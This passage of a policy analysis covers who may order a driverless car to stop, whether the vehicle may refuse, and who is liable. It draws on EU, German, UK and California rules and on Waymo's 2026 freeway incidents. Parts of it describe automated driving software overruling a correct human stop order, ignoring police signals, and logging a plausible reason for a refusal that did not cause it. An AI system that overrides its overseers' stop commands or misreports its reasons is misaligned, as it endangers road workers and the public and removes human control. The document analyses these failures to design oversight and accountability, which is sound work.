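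The European Union's regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, sets technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It provides for a "remote intervention operator", who can request a minimal risk manoeuvre but cannot drive the vehicle. Liability falls under national law and the EU's separate rules on defective products.

A United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. The draft sets a standard for approving vehicles and leaves liability to each country.

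Germany's ordinance on remote driving took effect on December 1, 2025, as a five-year trial. It treats the remote operator as the vehicle's driver. The operator brakes directly, so the stop does not normally depend on an ADS accepting it.

In the United States, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced on March 31 that he would soon introduce a federal bill. It would set standards for remote staff's locations and qualifications and for signal delay, and would require companies to report on their remote operations. The announcement does not include a rule on who prevails when the remote operator and the onboard system disagree. On the same day, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations, though he accepted that remote staff may be "an important redundancy mechanism".

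| Legal text | Status | Remote stop | May the vehicle refuse? | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2026 rules | Adopted, with staged start dates | Remote assistant or remote driver | Not stated, but the required ability to stop it implies no | The manufacturer must be able to pay damages |
| British Act of 2024 | Enacted, awaiting full implementation | Depends on rules for licensed operators | Not settled by the Act | The insurer pays first and can recover from whoever was at fault |
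| EU regulation 2022/1426 | Adopted | Remote intervention operator, by request | Left open by the word "request" | National law and product liability rules |
| UN regulation on ADS | Draft approved by a working party in January 2026 | A matter for vehicle approval | A matter for vehicle approval | National law |
| German remote driving ordinance | In force as a trial | Remote driver, by braking | Not normally an issue | The remote driver as a driver, and the vehicle's keeper |
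| Markey's federal bill | Announced only | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |

The British approach to compensation is the most useful for a person hurt in a disputed stop, because they can be paid before anyone establishes whether the operator or the software was wrong.

### Police, fire crews, road workers and passengers

People at the roadside may know about a danger before remote staff do or the vehicle detects it. Since July 1, 2026, companies running driverless cars in California have had to certify that emergency officials can reach remote staff within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice device on the vehicle. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. During a traffic stop, remote staff must obey the police and must not move the vehicle unless an officer tells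 them to.

The word "or" in that list weakens the requirement, because a company could argue that it complies if its staff can immobilise a car but cannot reverse it over a curb for a fire engine. The rules also let police and firefighters use a vehicle's override system directly, but only if the manufacturer has fitted one.

Thirty seconds is quick enough for a car stopped in front of a fire station, but a car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres in that time. Emergency officials can also send an electronic message closing an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This suits a fire or a flood, but when the danger is on the road immediately ahead, the vehicle has to recognise the officer's signal itself.

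Road workers have less explicit authority. The rules for heavy trucks require remote staff to follow directions from traffic control personnel when a route needs a detour. For cars, a worker with a stop sign depends mainly on the general requirement that manufacturers design the ADS to comply with traffic law. If the software does not recognize the worker's instruction, the instruction has no effect, and a road crew cannot be expected to phone every company whose cars might pass.

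In California, passengers can choose a destination and talk to remote staff, but they have no role in operating the vehicle. In Germany, anyone on board can deactivate a driverless vehicle, and the EU regulation requires that passengers have a way to request a stop.

An incident in May 2026 shows why a passenger might need to stop the car. A Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a freeway construction zone with police behind it. Slade could see the construction signs and lights, and told CBS News he had thought they were going to die. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the car eventually left the freeway.

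A passenger sees the road without delay, but may be drunk, frightened or a child, and may not notice a truck behind. A passenger's button should normally make the ADS pull over at the next suitable place rather than brake in a live lane. An emergency official who can see the whole scene has stronger grounds for ordering an immediate stop.

Someone may also impersonate an official. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. Since a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong movement, a car can accept a "stop" from almost anyone but should demand better evidence for a "go". Someone who wants to rob or harass passengers could trap a car that stops for anyone, so remote staff still need a way to release it.

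### The freeway incidents of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another driverless Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break. In a traffic break, also called a rolling roadblock, patrol cars weave slowly across every lane with their lights on, holding traffic back so crews can clear the road ahead.

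Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a less reliable source, cites the Highway Patrol as saying that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers and that they had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

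The news accounts do not mention a remote agent in either incident. On the freeway, the officers gave their order by weaving their cars across the road, and the Waymo seems not to have understood it. A legal duty to obey stop orders does not help much when the vehicle does not recognize the order. The 30-second telephone line does not help much either, because an officer cannot call while weaving across a freeway. The Highway Patrol could warn companies before planned traffic breaks, but the closed area would have to move with the patrol cars.

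The California DMV modified Waymo's permit on November 11 to ban its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Both steps became public on November 17. Waymo continued to offer rides on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

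Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but the DMV does not have to wait for either before acting. Under California's rules, an "imminent hazard" exists if severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation can be completed. The department based its finding on Waymo vehicles repeatedly entering zones where people were working.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* and CBS News. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite those corrections.

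On November 20 Waymo issued another recall, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan describes it as one recall, but SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports two filings. The remedy is a software update.

The ban works much like the asymmetric rule, applied to a whole fleet. The department can impose a restriction immediately without the company's consent. Waymo may request a hearing within five days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to satisfy the department with evidence that its corrections work.

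### Whether an adviser has a driver's duty

Robotaxi companies maintain that the ADS is always the driver, and that a remote assistant who advises it therefore does not have a driver's duties. AVSC's best practice supports this position because it keeps assistants out of safety-critical functions.

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman argues that dividing people into "assistants" and "drivers" is too coarse. He distinguishes six roles, each of which can be performed on site or remotely.

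| Role | What the person does | Main safety duty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Steers or controls speed continuously | Drive with care |
| Supervisor | Watches the automation all the time | Notice danger and intervene without being asked |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan | Take due care over that decision |
| Responder | Handles an open-ended problem, such as a crash scene | Choose sensible actions in time |
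| Standby | Waits to take on another role | Stay alert enough to respond |
| Maintainer | Repairs, checks and diagnoses the vehicle | Keep unsafe vehicles off the road |

The agent in Austin who answered the question about the school bus was making a decision. In Koopman's view, a vehicle requests an answer only because the answer will affect what it does. A person whose answer can put a car in motion therefore has some responsibility for safety, even if the software does all the steering.

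California's definitions partly support him. They include recognising and classifying objects in the dynamic driving task, and define a remote driver as someone who performs any part of that task in real time. Read literally, they could make an agent who identifies a school bus a remote driver. The companies can reasonably answer that the definition of a remote assistant specifically covers information and advice. But the state still requires assistants to have training, a licence and certification for each type of request, which would be hard to explain if assistants had no effect on safety.

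Certification by type of request is closer to Koopman's approach than to a simple division between assistants and drivers. His categories can be hard to apply because an agent who answers whether a light is red may, a minute later, be working out how to free a stranded car. The company would need to record when the role changed, since the agent's duty changes with it.

### A wrong answer followed, a right order refused

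Suppose a remote agent wrongly tells a car that a school bus has no active signals, and the car drives on and hits a child. If the ADS is the only driver, the family may have to prove that the software was defective. The manufacturer could reply that the software worked as designed and that it is reasonable to rely on agents who are right 98% of the time. If the agent has no driver's duty either, there may be nobody clearly at fault.

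Koopman calls this "accountability laundering". He argues that a computer is not a legal person and has no established duty of care to other road users. He would instead hold the agent and the employer accountable, and blame the company's procedures if a confusing prompt made the mistake likely. The manufacturer and the operating company should divide the cost between themselves, without making the victim work out who was wrong.

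The companies could fairly respond that calling an agent an "assistant" does not exempt the employer from the law, since employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, whether or not they are drivers. The label still matters because it affects how much care a court expects of the agent. Responsibility is also harder to establish when the agent works for a contractor, which California allows.

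Suppose a firefighter telephones the control room and an agent orders the car to stop, but the software rejects the order and the car drives over a hose. Under the companies' principle, a company that gives its software the final decision cannot blame the agent for the result. Koopman's roles lead to the same conclusion, since the agent did what the role required.

His roles of supervisor and decider are more useful if the order came too late. A supervisor should have been watching and may be at fault for not noticing the hose sooner, but a decider had no duty to watch, so the delay would result from how the company organised its staff.

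In California, the refusal could also break the rules even if it caused no damage, because the agent could not in practice stop the vehicle. In the school bus example, police could issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. The notice concerns the traffic violation, so police can issue it before anyone knows who gave the wrong answer.

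The two positions can be combined. A manufacturer that insists its ADS is the driver should compensate victims as a driver would, including when the ADS followed bad advice. Koopman's roles can then be used to determine what each worker should have done, and whether to respond with discipline, better training or a redesigned prompt. The manufacturer would also have a financial reason to improve the onboard check, since it would pay for harm caused by wrong answers the check failed to catch.

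### What the vehicle and the control room should record

The rules on who may order a stop and who answers for a refusal cannot be applied fairly without a record of what the remote operator and the onboard system each did. California requires deployed vehicles to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. The deployment rules do not specifically require a log of remote instructions, although the DMV can request more information about an incident.

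That minimum would miss much of what matters in a disputed stop. The Austin car didn't hit anything, so a recorder triggered by a collision would not have saved any data. In the Cruise case, the dragging came after the first impact, outside the period the rule covers. The EU regulation is better on this point because it requires vehicles to record, among other events, requests to the remote operator and the operator's input.

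For each remote instruction, an investigator would need:

- the operator's role, the question on the screen and the images the operator saw;
- the exact instruction, the time it was sent and the age of the picture at that moment;
- the time the vehicle received it, measured against the same clock;
- the vehicle's response, whether it obeyed, delayed, changed or refused the instruction;
- the reason for any refusal, with the sensor data and software version behind it;
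- what the vehicle then did, including when the brakes took effect.

An investigator could use these records to tell apart failures that look the same on a bystander's video. In each case below, a car drives over a fire hose.

| What the log contains | Likely failure | What to investigate next |
|---|---|---|
| No stop order | Nobody noticed the hose | Whether anyone had a duty to watch |
| An order sent but never received | The connection failed | Whether the car should have stopped by itself |
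| An order received after the car reached the hose | The decision or the signal took too long | The operator's workload and the age of the picture |
| An order received in time and refused because the road was "clear" | The software overruled a correct order | Why the software had the power to refuse |
| An order received in time and refused because the car was on a rail crossing | Possibly none | Whether the car cleared the tracks and then stopped |

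A written reason for refusing a stop needs to be checked. If one part of the software makes the decision and another generates the explanation, the log may contain a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. Engineers should be able to replay the sensor data through the same software version and see whether removing the stated reason changes the result.

The text records would need little storage. If its vehicles made one request every 10 miles, Waymo's fleet in February 2026 would have made about 2,400 requests an hour. At 10 kilobytes each, the records would take up 24 megabytes an hour. Thirty seconds of video from four cameras, at 8 megabits per second each, would add about 120 megabytes per request, or 288 gigabytes an hour. A company could reasonably keep every text record, but keep video only for stop orders, refusals and a random sample of ordinary requests, so that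 investigators could also find some of the wrong answers that the vehicle accepted.

The company usually holds all of this evidence and may have reason not to produce it. The EU's new product liability directive offers one remedy, for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a court orders a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. Under a similar rule for refused stops, a manufacturer that could not produce the log would have to prove that its vehicle was right to keep moving.
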